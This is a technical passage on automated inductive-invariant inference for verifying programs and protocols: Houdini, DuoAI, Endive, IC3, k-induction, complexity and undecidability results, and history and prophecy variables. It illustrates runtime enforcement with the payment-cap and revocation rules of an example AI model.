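An algorithm can also begin with a long list of candidate clauses and remove the ones that fail, instead of building up an invariant clause by clause. Houdini (2001) works this way. It first removes any clause that is false in an initial state. It then assumes all the remaining clauses, looks for a step that breaks one of them, removes that clause and repeats. *Induction Duality* (Padon, Wilcox and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as the largest inductive subset of the list.

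Removing a clause this way never discards one that could belong to an inductive group. Suppose a step starts in a state that satisfies all the remaining clauses and ends in one that breaks clause c. Any inductive group of clauses taken from the list is true in the first state, so it must also be true in the second. Clause c is false in the second state, so it cannot belong to the group.

One of Padon and colleagues' examples has three variables, a, b and c, that start at 0. Each step sets a to a + b, b to b + c, and c to c + a + 1, using the old values. The property is a ≥ 0. Suppose the candidates are a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0, c ≥ 0, a = 0 and b ≤ c. All five are true in the first three states of the run. The state (0, 1, 1) satisfies all five and leads to (1, 2, 2), so Houdini removes a = 0. The state (0, 2, 2) leads to (2, 4, 3), so Houdini also removes b ≤ c. The other three clauses pass. None of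 them is inductive alone, and no two of them are inductive together, so a method that adds one fully inductive clause at a time could not add any of them. Houdini keeps all three because it assumes them together from the beginning.

The hard part is getting the right clauses onto the list. In the example with the varying lowest bit, each clause of the invariant has only two literals. If n = 32, there are 64 variables and 8,064 possible two-literal clauses, so Houdini could start with all of them and find the invariant. With three literals per clause, the list would have 333,312 entries, and with five, about 244 million. If the list is too short, Houdini still returns an inductive set of clauses, but it may be too weak to imply the property.

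Tools for network protocols shorten the list of candidate conditions by simulating the protocol first. *DuoAI* (Yao, Tao and colleagues, 2022) runs a protocol with various numbers of nodes and records the states it reaches. A condition that is false in a recorded state cannot be an invariant, so the tool can reject it without using a solver. It then tries slightly weaker conditions. For example, "every node has voted for itself" soon fails, so DuoAI tries "some node has voted for itself" and "every node has voted for itself or is a leader". When a condition holds in all the recorded states, DuoAI does not need to list the weaker conditions that follow from it.

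Yao and colleagues demonstrate this on a simple protocol for agreeing on a value. Each node votes once, a node with votes from a whole quorum becomes leader, and a leader decides on a value. Any two quorums have at least one node in common. The nodes should never decide on two different values, and the proof needs four more clauses:

- A node that has voted is recorded as having voted.
- No node votes for two different nodes.
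- Every member of some quorum has voted for the leader.
- Only a leader decides on a value.

The search space for this protocol contains more than 35,000 formulas. DuoAI compared them with the recorded states and kept 19 candidates, including versions of the four it needed. The 19 candidates and the property together passed the preservation check on the first attempt. If they had failed, DuoAI would have weakened the failing candidates and tried again.

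The third clause requires a certain quorum to exist, and solvers are slow with such statements. DuoAI therefore runs a second search in parallel, which weakens only the "for all nodes" clauses until they are inductive, then adds a few "there exists" clauses at a time until the property follows. DistAI, an earlier tool from the same group, also simulates and then weakens, but it can only find invariants without "there exists".

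Schultz and colleagues' tool, Endive, first collects conditions that are true in every reachable state of a small version of the protocol, such as one with two servers and two clients. These conditions need not be inductive. Endive then follows the manual loop, generating counterexamples to induction for the current candidate invariant, adding the collected condition that excludes the most of them, and repeating. For the lock service, adding the condition "if a lock is free, no client holds it" is enough.

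Endive's invariants hold in every reachable state of the small version, because a model checker has examined all of those states. But a condition that holds with two servers may fail with five. Endive also generates counterexamples by random sampling, so it may miss some. Schultz and colleagues therefore checked each final invariant in their evaluation with a separate proof system that covers all sizes, and all of them passed.

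Two other tools, SWISS and IC3PO, look for clauses that are inductive given the ones already found. SWISS goes through small formulas systematically. IC3PO runs a version of IC3 on a small protocol, then turns a clause about particular nodes into one about all nodes, which it can do because the nodes are interchangeable. It increases the protocol's size until the invariant stops changing.

### Choosing the form of the answer in advance

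Some methods are fast because they consider only invariants of a certain form. Before IC3, Bradley worked on a method that looked for clauses of the form ax + by + c ≥ 0, where the algorithm chooses the numbers a, b and c. In the first of his two programs, where each step adds 1 to x and the old x to y, the state x = −1, y = 1 is a counterexample to y ≥ 1 being inductive. To exclude this state, the numbers must satisfy −a + b + c < 0. Setting a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0 does this and gives the inductive clause x ≥ 0.

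*Abstract interpretation* limits the answer to a chosen family of conditions, such as a range for each variable. It starts with the initial states, adds the states that one step can reach, and rounds the result up to the nearest member of the family. It repeats this until a step adds nothing new, so the result is always inductive. Bradley's second program sets both x and y to x + y. The range for each variable starts as [1, 1] and grows to [1, 2], then [1, 4]. Because the upper limits keep growing, the method replaces them with infinity. This gives x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1, which proves the property without anyone having to notice that the clauses depend on each other.

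With the wrong family, the result may be too weak to prove the claim. For the counter that starts at 0 and increases by 2, ranges give x ≥ 0, which does not rule out 7. A family that records only whether each variable is odd or even proves that x is never 7.

*Interpolation* derives conditions from proofs, so it does not need a family. A solver first proves that no run of k steps from the current set of states reaches a violation. It then extracts from the proof a condition that covers every state one step away and excludes every state from which a violation is possible in the remaining k − 1 steps. The algorithm adds the states that satisfy this condition to the current set and repeats. If this adds no new states, the set is an inductive invariant. If a violation becomes possible within k steps, the algorithm increases k and starts again from the initial states.

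For the same counter, let k = 3. After one step x is 2, and the condition must exclude 3, 5 and 7. Both "x is even" and "x is less than 3" qualify, but only the first is an invariant. The second allows x = 1, which reaches 7 in three steps, so the algorithm has to start again with a larger k. Which condition it gets depends on how the solver happened to prove the short runs safe. Interpolation relies on the reasoning in that proof also applying to all runs, which is not guaranteed.

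### Assuming the property for several states

*K-induction* keeps the property as it is and strengthens the assumption. Instead of assuming the property in one state, it assumes it in k consecutive states:

P(s₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ) ∧ Step(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) ⇒ P(sₖ₊₁)

The algorithm must also check directly that the property holds in the first k states of every run. If the implication fails, it increases k.

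This helps when an unreachable state can satisfy the property for only a few steps before violating it. In the four-state system, the check fails from C when k = 1, and from B followed by C when k = 2. It also fails for every larger k, because the system can stay in B for any number of steps before moving to C. In their slides, Somenzi and Bradley also require the k states to be different, which is safe because any run to a violation can be shortened until no state repeats. The check then passes at k = 3, since no other state leads to B.

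With this requirement, some k always works if the system is finite and the property is true, but it may be enormous. In the example with the varying lowest bit, any odd number can lead to any other, so a sequence can pass through all the other odd numbers before it reaches the one whose bits are all 1. For n = 32, k must exceed two billion.

In an infinite system, k-induction may fail for every k. In Bradley's first program, start from x = −10, y = 25. The values of y are 25, 15, 6 and −2, so the property y ≥ 1 holds in three consecutive states and then fails. A similar sequence exists for every k. If x starts at −k and y at k(k + 1)/2, the next k steps subtract k, k − 1 and so on down to 1 from y, so y is 1 after k − 1 steps and 0 after k. Requiring the states to be different does not help, because x changes at every step and they already are. The clause x ≥ 0 rules out all these sequences,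 but k-induction cannot find it.

### What a person still has to supply

All these methods need a transition model and a property. Most need something more, which limits the invariants they can find.

| Method | What a person supplies besides the model and the property |
|---|---|
| Manual loop | The reason why each state is unreachable |
| Backward blocking and IC3 | The basic facts that clauses may mention; for circuits, usually the individual bits |
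| Houdini | The full list of candidate clauses |
| DuoAI | A model in the restricted language of the tool Ivy, and the initial limits on the size of formulas |
| Endive | Basic facts, a pattern of "for all" and "there exists", and a small version of the protocol |
| Template methods | The form of the inequality |
| Abstract interpretation | The family of conditions |
| Interpolation | A model in a logic for which the solver can extract conditions from proofs |
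| K-induction | Nothing, or a limit on k |

For the lock service, the basic facts given to Endive were "the server's lock is free", "the client holds the server's lock" and "the client holds no locks". The pattern was "for every server and every client". Endive combines these facts using "not" and "or". The missing clause, "the server's lock is not free, or the client does not hold it", combines the first two facts. If nobody had listed the first fact, Endive could not have expressed the clause.

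The choice of basic facts also affects how long an invariant is. Fan and colleagues point out that a tool that can compare whole numbers needs only one clause to express that two counters are equal. If it can only refer to individual bits, it needs two clauses for each bit, so it has to find sixteen clauses for a pair of 8-bit counters.

A restricted logic makes the checks more reliable but gives the person more work. DuoAI and several similar tools use Ivy, whose language includes a part where a solver can always decide whether a clause passes the check. Schultz and colleagues note that rewriting a protocol to fit this part is difficult and must be done by hand. Endive accepts models in TLA+, a much more expressive language, so it searches only small versions of a protocol and leaves the general proof to a separate system.

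## How hard the search is in theory

Every method for finding invariants fails on some safe systems. Better engineering can remove some of these failures, but others follow from theorems about every method of a certain kind. The theorems concern three separate questions:

- *Safety*: do all runs avoid the violation?
- *Existence*: does the system have an inductive invariant in a given language, meaning a given set of conditions to choose from?
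- *Checking*: does one particular candidate pass initiation, preservation and sufficiency?

If the language contains an invariant that proves safety, the system is safe, but a safe system may have no such invariant in the language. In Bradley's first program, each step adds 1 to x and the old x to y, and the claim is y ≥ 1. Suppose the invariant may mention only y. It must allow the initial value y = 1, so it also allows the state x = −5, y = 1, which leads to y = −4. The program is safe, but no condition on y alone can prove it. Padon, Immerman and colleagues (2016) use a nearly identical program to make this point in *Decidability of Inferring Inductive Invariants*. They add that tools which search for invariants in a fixed language try to determine whether one exists, which is sometimes easier than determining whether the system is safe.

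### Short invariants for finite systems

If each state is a list of n true-or-false values and the language allows every formula, a system is safe exactly when it has an invariant. Lahiri and Qadeer proved in 2009 that deciding whether an invariant exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially, for example as n² or n³. Some of these systems have only exponentially long invariants, which no algorithm could write out in reasonable time.

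*Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference*, by Yotam Feldman and colleagues, therefore studies the narrower question of whether the system has an invariant of polynomial length, meaning one with no more clauses than some fixed polynomial in n. The paper proves that this question is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ. Problems in this class have the form "is there a y such that, for every x, a quick test succeeds?", where x and y are both short. Here y is a candidate invariant, x ranges over states and steps, and the test is the three checks. Checking one candidate involves only the "for every" part, which a solver handles by looking for a counterexample.

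"Complete" means that every problem in the class can be translated into a search for a short invariant. An efficient method for finding short invariants would therefore solve all of those problems efficiently. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists, even with a solver that answers each check instantly. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also settle the open P versus NP problem.

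Narrower languages make the search easier. If each clause may contain at most three literals, for example, Houdini can start with every such clause and needs only polynomially many solver calls. A similar method works if the number of clauses has a fixed limit instead. Either search may miss an invariant that exceeds its limit.

### A system that defeats one-step questions

IC3 and many related algorithms learn about a system's steps only by asking a solver whether every step from a state that satisfies A leads to a state that satisfies B, where the algorithm chooses A and B. Feldman and colleagues prove that any method limited to such questions needs exponentially many of them in the worst case, even with unlimited computing power between questions. The result depends on no unproved assumption, because the theorem counts questions instead of computing time.

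The proof uses a system that can be pictured as reading a grid with 2ᵏ rows and 2ᵏ columns, one cell per step, row by row. Each cell contains "pass" or "fail". The system records whether the current row has contained a fail and whether any completed row was all passes. At the end, it raises an alarm if no row was all passes. The property is that the alarm never goes off, so the system is safe exactly when some row contains only passes.

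A state needs only 2k + 3 true-or-false variables: k for the row, k for the column and three flags. When the system is safe, it also has a short invariant. Let v be the first row with only passes. The invariant has three parts, which together need at most 2k + 1 clauses:

- The alarm is off.
- If the system has not yet completed a row of passes, the current row is no later than v.
- If, in addition, the current row has already contained a fail, it is earlier than v.

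Now suppose that the person answering the algorithm's questions has not decided what is in the grid. They answer "no" whenever some grid that fits all their earlier answers would allow a counterexample. A counterexample is a single step, which depends on at most one cell, so each "no" fixes the content of at most one cell. They answer "yes" only when no grid that fits the earlier answers allows a counterexample, so a "yes" adds no information.

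Fewer than 2ᵏ questions fix fewer than 2ᵏ cells. The grid has 2ᵏ rows, so at least one row has no fixed cells. If every unfixed cell contains a pass, that row is all passes and the system is safe. But each row also has 2ᵏ cells, so every row has at least one unfixed cell. If every unfixed cell contains a fail instead, every row has a fail and the system is unsafe. Both grids fit all the answers so far, so the algorithm cannot determine whether an invariant exists. With k = 32, the system has 67 variables and an invariant of at most 65 clauses, but the algorithm may need more than four billion questions.

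Feldman and colleagues call the result surprising. There are only exponentially many short candidates, so an algorithm that could halve their number with each question would need only polynomially many questions. The theorem shows that one-step questions do not allow such halving. It also means no rule for choosing which literals to remove can make IC3 efficient on every system with a short invariant. Interpolation, which looks several steps ahead, still needs exponentially many questions if each question covers only polynomially many steps.

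### Asking only whether a candidate is inductive

Some methods that learn invariants use the solver only to check complete candidates. For each candidate, the solver either accepts it or returns a counterexample to induction. Feldman and colleagues prove that this restriction can make the search exponentially longer.

They compare the two kinds of question on *maximal* systems, which allow every step that does not break a particular invariant. Such a system can go from any state that satisfies the invariant to any other that does, and from any state outside it to any state at all. One example is a version of the even-number system with the varying lowest bit. Removing literals under the one-step test finds the invariant in polynomially many checks, as in that example, provided the invariant's clauses have the same simple form. Any method limited to checking whether a candidate is inductive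 needs exponentially many checks for the same class of systems.

The proof reuses the grid. Suppose a method could find the invariant of every maximal system in a small number of questions, whichever counterexamples it received. Take a safe grid system and the maximal system with the same invariant. Every step of the grid system is also a step of the maximal one, so every counterexample from the grid system is also a counterexample for the maximal system. The method would therefore find the grid system's invariant just as quickly, which is impossible.

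One-step questions do better because an algorithm can find out whether a state of a maximal system is reachable just by asking whether it is an initial state or one step away from one. A counterexample to induction is a pair of states, and it doesn't show whether either state is reachable. Feldman and colleagues prove more generally that learning from such pairs can be harder than learning from single states labelled as inside or outside the invariant. Their bound assumes the least helpful counterexamples, and they do not claim that IC3 is always faster.

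### A safe program with no linear invariant

No algorithm can decide safety for every program with unbounded integers. Even a program with two counters, which it can only increase, decrease and compare with zero, can carry out any computation. So no algorithm can decide in general whether such a *counter machine* halts, and "the machine never halts" is a safety property.

Shoham (2018), in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants*, shows that the existence question is no easier for *linear integer arithmetic*. Conditions in this language can add variables, multiply them by fixed numbers, compare the results and combine comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", but they cannot multiply one variable by another.

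Shoham begins with a safe program that has no invariant in this language. The program takes a positive integer x, sets y1 and y2 to 0, and runs two loops. The first adds x to y1 exactly x times, so y1 ends at x². The second adds x to y2 exactly 2x times, so y2 ends at 2x². The variables z1 and z2 count the passes left in each loop. The claim is that y2 = 2·y1 at the end. Every step uses only linear arithmetic.

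Consider the states between the two loops. Any linear condition can be rewritten as a finite list of alternatives, each a set of inequalities that must all hold. The invariant must include the state for every even x. There are infinitely many of these and only finitely many alternatives, so two of the states must satisfy the same alternative. The state halfway between them then satisfies it too, because a linear inequality that holds at two points also holds halfway between them. If the two states come from x = 2 and x = 4, for example, the invariant must also allow the state in the last row of this table:

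| State between the loops | x | y1 | Passes left in the second loop (z2) | Final y2 | 2·y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From input 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| From input 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Halfway between | 3 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 20 |

The halfway state is unreachable and leads to a violation. The same happens for any two different even inputs n and m, because 2·y1 exceeds the final y2 by (n − m)²/2. So every linear condition that holds in all reachable states also holds in a state that leads to a violation.

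The invariant is short if it can use multiplication. Its main clauses are y1 = x·(x − z1) and y2 = x·(2x − z2), which express each total as x times the number of passes completed. The other clauses require that neither count of remaining passes is negative and that z1 is 0 once the first loop has finished.

To prove that no algorithm can decide whether a linear invariant exists, Shoham runs this program alongside an arbitrary counter machine and stops both when the machine halts. If the machine halts after k steps, a linear invariant exists. For inputs larger than k, the first loop never finishes, and after t passes y1 = t·x. Each of these equations is linear because t is a fixed number from 0 to k. The remaining inputs lead to only finitely many states, which the invariant can list. If the machine never halts, a version of the halfway argument shows that no linear invariant exists. An algorithm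 that decided whether one exists would therefore also decide whether the machine halts. The combined program is safe in both cases, so knowing that it is safe would not help.

A related question is whether an algorithm can always decide if a program has a polyhedral invariant. A *polyhedron* is a set of states defined by any finite number of linear inequalities joined by "and". Program analysis tools have searched for invariants of this form since the 1970s, using methods that sometimes miss one that exists. David Monniaux had hoped to "vindicate forty years of research on heuristics" by proving that no algorithm can always decide the question. *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems* (2017) proved this only for programs that include a quadratic test. The question stayed open for purely linear programs until September 2026, when *The existence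 of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (Monniaux, 2026) proved that no such algorithm exists for them, even with only six numerical variables.

The new proof also starts with a counter machine. A linear program simulates the machine while keeping a clock t and a second number equal to t(t + 1)/2, so its states follow a parabola. Extra steps move back down the curve and reach a violation only from a point below it. If the machine halts, the run has finitely many points, and some polyhedron encloses them and excludes the violation. If it runs forever, any polyhedron that contains all the points also contains a straight line that continues forever as t grows. The parabola eventually rises above that line, so the polyhedron includes points below the curve from which the program reaches a violation.

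An algorithm can still list every polyhedron and check each one. This search eventually finds a suitable polyhedron if one exists, and otherwise never ends.

### Languages in which the search always ends

Fixing the form of the invariant can make it decidable whether one exists. Suppose the program is linear and the invariant must be a range for each variable. Then only the end points are unknown, and the claim that all three checks pass for some choice of end points is a statement of linear arithmetic, which a known procedure can decide. Monniaux notes that the procedure does not scale, so practical tools use other methods.

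Some families of conditions allow a simpler procedure. *Affine equalities* are equations such as x + 2y = 3, and the states that satisfy a set of them form a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* uses abstract interpretation to find invariants in this family for programs whose updates are linear and whose tests are linear equations. Whenever the algorithm enlarges the set of states for some place in the program, the dimension of that set rises by at least 1, so the growth must stop. The result is the smallest invariant in the family, so if it is too weak to prove the property, every other invariant in the family is too.

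For the same programs, no algorithm can decide whether a given equation always holds at a given point in the program. The search algorithm only has to decide whether some invariant in the family proves the property, and a property can be true without such an invariant. For example, suppose x is either 1 or −1 and the program fails if x = 0. The program never fails, but the smallest set of the allowed form that contains 1 and −1 is the whole number line, which includes 0, so the algorithm correctly reports that no invariant in the family proves the property.

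Padon and colleagues found a similar difference for programs that work on linked lists, in which each item points to the next. No algorithm can decide safety for all such programs, but one can decide whether a program has an invariant made only of "for all" statements about the items. A "for all" statement stays true when items are removed, so an invariant that excludes one arrangement of items must also exclude every larger arrangement that contains it. The algorithm repeatedly finds a counterexample and excludes it along with every larger arrangement that contains it. Unlike IC3, it needs no guess about how far to generalise, because it excludes only what every such invariant must exclude.

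The search ends because of Kruskal's tree theorem, which implies that in any infinite sequence of such arrangements, one fits inside a later one. The algorithm has already excluded everything that contains an earlier arrangement, so it cannot keep finding new ones forever. It either reaches an invariant or has to exclude an initial state, in which case no "for all" invariant exists. The running time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

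Small extensions to the language remove this guarantee. If the invariant may also include "there exists" statements, no algorithm can always decide whether one exists, although an algorithm can still check a given candidate. Existence is also undecidable with only "for all" statements if the model includes one unrestricted relation between pairs of items, such as which computers in a network can contact each other. That relation can form rings of any size from three computers up, and no ring contains a smaller one, so the search might exclude one ring after another forever. Padon and colleagues restored the guarantee for one model of a network switch by limiting how often such relations may appear in each clause.

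Restricting what the system can do also helps. A *vector addition system* has counters that it can increase and decrease but cannot test for zero. *A Forward-Only Construction of Semilinear Inductive Invariants for VAS* (2026) gives a new proof that every safe system of this kind has an invariant in linear integer arithmetic. An algorithm can therefore decide safety by listing runs and candidate invariants in parallel, since one of the two searches must eventually succeed.

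### When checking is the hard part

A richer language can express more invariants, but it can also make them harder to check. For full integer arithmetic, which allows variables to be multiplied together, no algorithm can decide every statement. A solver may therefore run forever on a preservation check even when the invariant is correct. Some of these checks are still easy, such as the one for Shoham's program, which takes only a few lines of school algebra.

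Cook studied what remains provable in such languages. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved if an algorithm can list the axioms. Hoare's rules reduce claims about a program to statements about its variables, so what they can prove depends on what can be proved in arithmetic. *Completeness of the Hoare rules*, a textbook chapter, explains that the rules therefore cannot prove everything true of a program, and that Cook's approach separates this limitation from any gap in the rules themselves.

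Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, proved that, under two assumptions, a Hoare-style system for a small programming language can prove every true claim about what holds when a program finishes. The first assumption is that every true statement in the language of conditions is available for use in proofs. The second is that this language can express the conditions needed between the parts of a program, including loop invariants. The result is now called *relative completeness*.

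Full arithmetic meets the second assumption. It can encode a whole run as a single number, so a formula can express the condition "some run reaches this state". That formula defines the set of all reachable states, which is always an inductive invariant. Every safe program therefore has an invariant in full arithmetic, but no algorithm can check every candidate.

The table shows which questions an algorithm can always answer, given enough time and memory.

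| Systems | Language of the invariant | Safety | Existence | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | All formulas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear integer programs | A range for each variable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linear integer programs | Linear integer arithmetic | No | No | Yes |
| Linear integer programs | Full integer arithmetic | No | No | No |
| Linked-list programs | "For all" statements | No | Yes | Yes |
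| Linked-list programs | "For all" and "there exists" statements, not nested | No | No | Yes |

Part of Ivy's language is restricted so that a solver can finish every check. It is based on *effectively propositional logic*, which has no arithmetic and limits how formulas may combine "for all" with "there exists". If any structure satisfies a formula in this logic, a finite one of limited size does too, so a failed check always gives a finite counterexample that a person can examine. With less restricted logics, results can be erratic. According to an abstract in the online archive of CPS-VO, a research network for cyber-physical systems, automated provers are extremely sensitive to minor changes, which makes proofs hard to complete.

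### What the limits mean for designers

The bounds for finite systems describe the worst case. They show that there are systems on which every method of a certain kind fails, but not that such systems are common among real circuits and protocols. Despite these bounds, IC3 has greatly improved the verification of realistic hardware.

The bound on one-step questions also assumes that the algorithm cannot read the system's description. It relates the number of questions to the number of variables. The proof allows any pattern of passes and fails in the grid, including patterns with no short description. If the description is short, a method with unlimited computing power could learn it from relatively few questions, as long as the questions can be exponentially long. The bound for methods that only propose complete candidates holds even for systems with short descriptions. The Σ₂ᴾ result applies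 even to algorithms that read the full description, but it too concerns the worst case.

In practice, the description often contains useful structure. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) argues that invariants are complex mainly because every step of the whole system must preserve them. Its method divides the system into components and finds a simpler invariant for each, based on stated assumptions about the others. Together, the component invariants form an invariant for the whole system. Two case studies provided evidence that the method was faster than searching for a single global invariant.

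The limits on searching don't apply to a designer who knows why the system works. Someone who built the grid so that row v contains only passes can write the invariant without searching for v, though a solver still has to confirm that the row has no fails. The same would be true of a planning program that could output the reason its plan was safe.

Even a designer who fully understands Shoham's program cannot write a linear invariant for it, because none exists. A reason that is simple to explain may also be very long in the language the solver accepts. *CIll* warns that an invariant may have no concise form even when people can describe it at a high level.

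A designer can also change the system until it has an invariant that is easy to express and check. From limited contact with people who build such systems, Padon and colleagues found that these builders were willing to change their programs if a tool clearly explained why no invariant could be expressed in the tool's language.

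## History variables, for properties that depend on the path taken

An AI assistant pays bills for its user. No single transfer may exceed 100, and their total may not exceed 1,000. A reviewer who only checks each transfer against the limit of 100 will approve eleven transfers of 100, which total 1,100.

A more complex condition on the current state may not help. Suppose the state records only the account balance and the payment request the assistant is working on. Two runs start with a balance of 5,000. In the first, the assistant makes ten transfers of 100, and then a deposit of 1,000 arrives. In the second, nothing has happened yet. If the next request is for 100, both runs are in the same state, but paying breaks the cap only in the first run. Any condition on this state is either true in both runs or false in both, so none can express the cap.

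The model needs a *history variable*, a variable that records something about the steps already taken. History variables are one kind of *auxiliary variable*, a variable added to a model only for the proof, without changing what the system can do.

### A payment cap and a revocation rule

For the cap, let the variable `spent` start at 0, and let each transfer of an amount `v` add `v` to it. The claim about the whole run is now a condition on single states, `spent ≤ 1,000`. This condition still fails the preservation check, because a transfer of 100 takes `spent` from 950 to 1,050. A run can reach the state where `spent` is 950, so the fault is real, and the system has to change to allow a transfer of `v` only if `spent + v ≤ 1,000`.

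*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a similar assistant that also sends email. One rule is that it must send nothing after the user revokes access. Let the variable revoked start as false and become true permanently when the user revokes access. This flag alone can't express the rule as a condition on states, because it doesn't record whether the assistant sent anything afterwards. A second variable, lateSend, starts as false and becomes true if the assistant sends a message while revoked is true. The property is then that lateSend is false, and the new step rule lets the assistant send only if revoked is false.

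Both conditions now pass all three checks.

| Check | Cap, with I = "spent ≤ 1,000" | Revocation, with I = "lateSend is false" |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | spent starts at 0 | lateSend starts as false |
| Preservation | A transfer happens only if spent + v, the new value, is at most 1,000; no other step changes spent | A message goes out only if revoked is false, so lateSend stays false; no other step changes it |
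| Sufficiency | spent is the sum of all transfers so far | Any message sent after revocation would have made lateSend true |

Ray's own cap applies to each recipient on each day, so it needs a separate total for every pair of recipient and day. With twenty recipients and a cap of 1,000 each, the assistant could still pay out 20,000 in a day, and limiting that overall amount requires another total.

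The new step rules read `spent` and `revoked`, so both are now ordinary parts of the system, and the assistant's software has to store them. No rule reads `lateSend`, so it remains auxiliary and nobody has to implement it.

### Adding a record without changing the system

A proof about a model with an extra variable says nothing about the original system unless the two have the same runs. Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, give a rule for adding a history variable h that guarantees this:

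- The initial condition Init becomes Init ∧ h = e, where e may use the system's own variables.
- Each kind of step A becomes A ∧ h′ = f, where f may use the old value of h and both the old and the new values of the system's variables.
- Nothing else changes.

Every run of the original system is also a run of the extended model, with the values of h filled in, because the formulas give h a value in the first state and in each later state, and they never block a step. Conversely, deleting h from a run of the extended model leaves a run of the original. A reviewer can confirm that a variable follows the rule by reading the model, without thinking about its runs. The variable lateSend follows it, but spent doesn't, because in the new rule for transfers its value decides whether a step may happen.

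One of Lamport and Merz's toy examples is a server that receives integers one at a time. It answers Hi if the number is the largest so far, Lo if it is the smallest, Both if it is both and None if it is neither. For the inputs 5, 8, 3 and 6, the answers are Both, Hi, Lo and None. One version of the server stores the set of all numbers received, and another stores only the smallest and the largest. The task is to prove that the second version behaves as the first specifies.

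The standard method is to find a *refinement mapping*, which calculates the specification's variables from the implementation's current state. Here that would mean calculating the whole set from its smallest and largest members, which is impossible because, if they are 3 and 8, the set could be {3, 8} or {3, 5, 8}. Lamport and Merz therefore add a history variable h to the second version. It starts as the empty set, and each answer adds the latest number to it. The mapping then uses h as the set.

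The proof also needs a clause saying that, once a number has arrived, the server's stored smallest and largest numbers are the smallest and largest members of h. Without this clause, the check would include an unreachable state in which h is {1, 9} but the stored numbers are 3 and 8. Given the input 2, the second version would answer Lo, while a server that stored the set {1, 9} would answer None.

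History variables can also express the order of events. Lamport and Merz note that once a variable records when actions have occurred, the requirement that one kind of action come before another becomes an invariant.

### Owicki and Gries's variables for parallel programs

In *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I* (1976), Owicki and Gries included a rule for auxiliary variables in their method for proving parallel programs correct. They wrote that many people had independently recognised the need for such variables, and that the earliest reference they had found was by Clint.

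A small program shows why history variables are needed. Two processes run in parallel, and each adds 1 to x in a single indivisible step. Since x starts at 0, it should end at 2. Before the first process acts, x should be 0 or 1. But a proof that can refer only to x cannot use the fact that the second process has already acted when x is 1, so it has to allow for the second process raising x to 2 before the first process acts.

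The solution is to add variables y and z, which both start at 0. The first process sets y to 1 in the same step that adds 1 to x, and the second does the same with z. Then x = y + z in every state. At the end y and z are both 1, so x is 2. Owicki and Gries's rule lets us delete y and z from the program and keep the conclusion. The rule covers any set of variables that the program uses only in assignments to members of that set, so they can affect each other but nothing else. The starting condition and the conclusion must not contain them.

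Here y and z record only how far each process has got. If the state already includes each process's position in its program, the proof can use those positions instead, and *Control Predicates Are Better than Dummy Variables for Representing Program Control* favours this approach. But positions can't replace a running total, because an assistant may be at the same point in the program after two transfers as after ten.

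### Prophecy variables

In a note on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, his 1988 paper with Martín Abadi, Lamport recalls that Jim Saxe found a simple example for which history variables were not enough. To handle it, Lamport introduced the *prophecy variable*, an auxiliary variable that predicts a later step.

Lamport and Merz illustrate the problem with a system that sends integers. In the specification, the system chooses each number in advance and stores it until sending it, whereas in the implementation it chooses the number when sending it. An outside observer sees no difference. A refinement mapping has to calculate the stored number from the implementation's current state, but the implementation has not chosen it yet, and nothing in the past determines it.

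The proof adds a variable p, which can start as any integer. Each send step must send the number in p, and p can then change to any integer. The mapping uses p as the stored number. Unlike a history variable, p restricts which steps can happen. Every run of the original system is still possible, though, because p can always hold the number that the system sends next in that run.

The same difficulty arises when the specification has a set of items waiting to be sent and the implementation can also withdraw items from that set. From outside, withdrawing an item looks the same as never adding it. The prophecy variable labels each item "send" or "undo" when it joins the set, and the mapping includes only the items labelled "send". Abadi described this example as a highly simplified version of a real system.

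*Prophecy Made Simple* (Lamport and Merz, 2020) gives an example of a prediction that cannot come true. A counter can only increase, but an added variable may predict "stop", which no step fulfils. Once the variable predicts "stop", the model can take no further step. This is harmless in a proof of a safety property, because the original model also allowed the counter to halt at any time.

A refinement mapping needs a history variable when the specification remembers something for longer than necessary, and a prophecy variable when the specification makes a choice earlier than necessary. Abadi and Lamport proved that, under reasonable assumptions, if the implementation is correct, adding auxiliary variables always makes a mapping possible. Their original prophecy variables were hard to use, and Lamport and Merz never managed to apply them to a realistic example. The prophecy variables described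 here are Lamport and Merz's simpler replacement.

The payment cap and the revocation rule don't need prophecy variables, because a record of the past is always enough to express a safety property.

### Recording the whole history

The most complete history variable, h, lists every state and step so far. If a run violates a safety property, it has some finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the property. The property therefore holds if h is never such a beginning. Because h is part of each state in the extended model, this is a condition on single states, so every safety property can be turned into an invariant this way. In a note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport describes this as the limiting case, in which a proof about whole runs only looks like a proof about states.

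Most properties need a much shorter record. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider described safety properties in terms of automata, simple machines that read a run one step at a time. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) named the automata for safety properties *security automata* and used them to monitor running systems. Before each system step, the monitor checks whether the automaton has a move for it. If it does, the system and the automaton both advance; otherwise, the monitor stops the system.

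One of Schneider's policies is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton for this policy has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the "file read" state, which has no transition for sending. The automaton's state acts as the record of the past. To enforce several policies, it is enough to run one automaton for each, since together they allow only steps that satisfy every policy.

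How much an automaton must store depends on the property. It can treat two pasts as the same if every continuation is either acceptable after both or unacceptable after both. For the payment cap, two lists of transfers with the same total are interchangeable, so the automaton only needs to store the total. If amounts are whole numbers, there are only 1,001 totals within the cap. Schneider also gives an example that needs unlimited memory, the property that x equals the sum of all its earlier values at every step. He expected policies for real systems to need only modest amounts.

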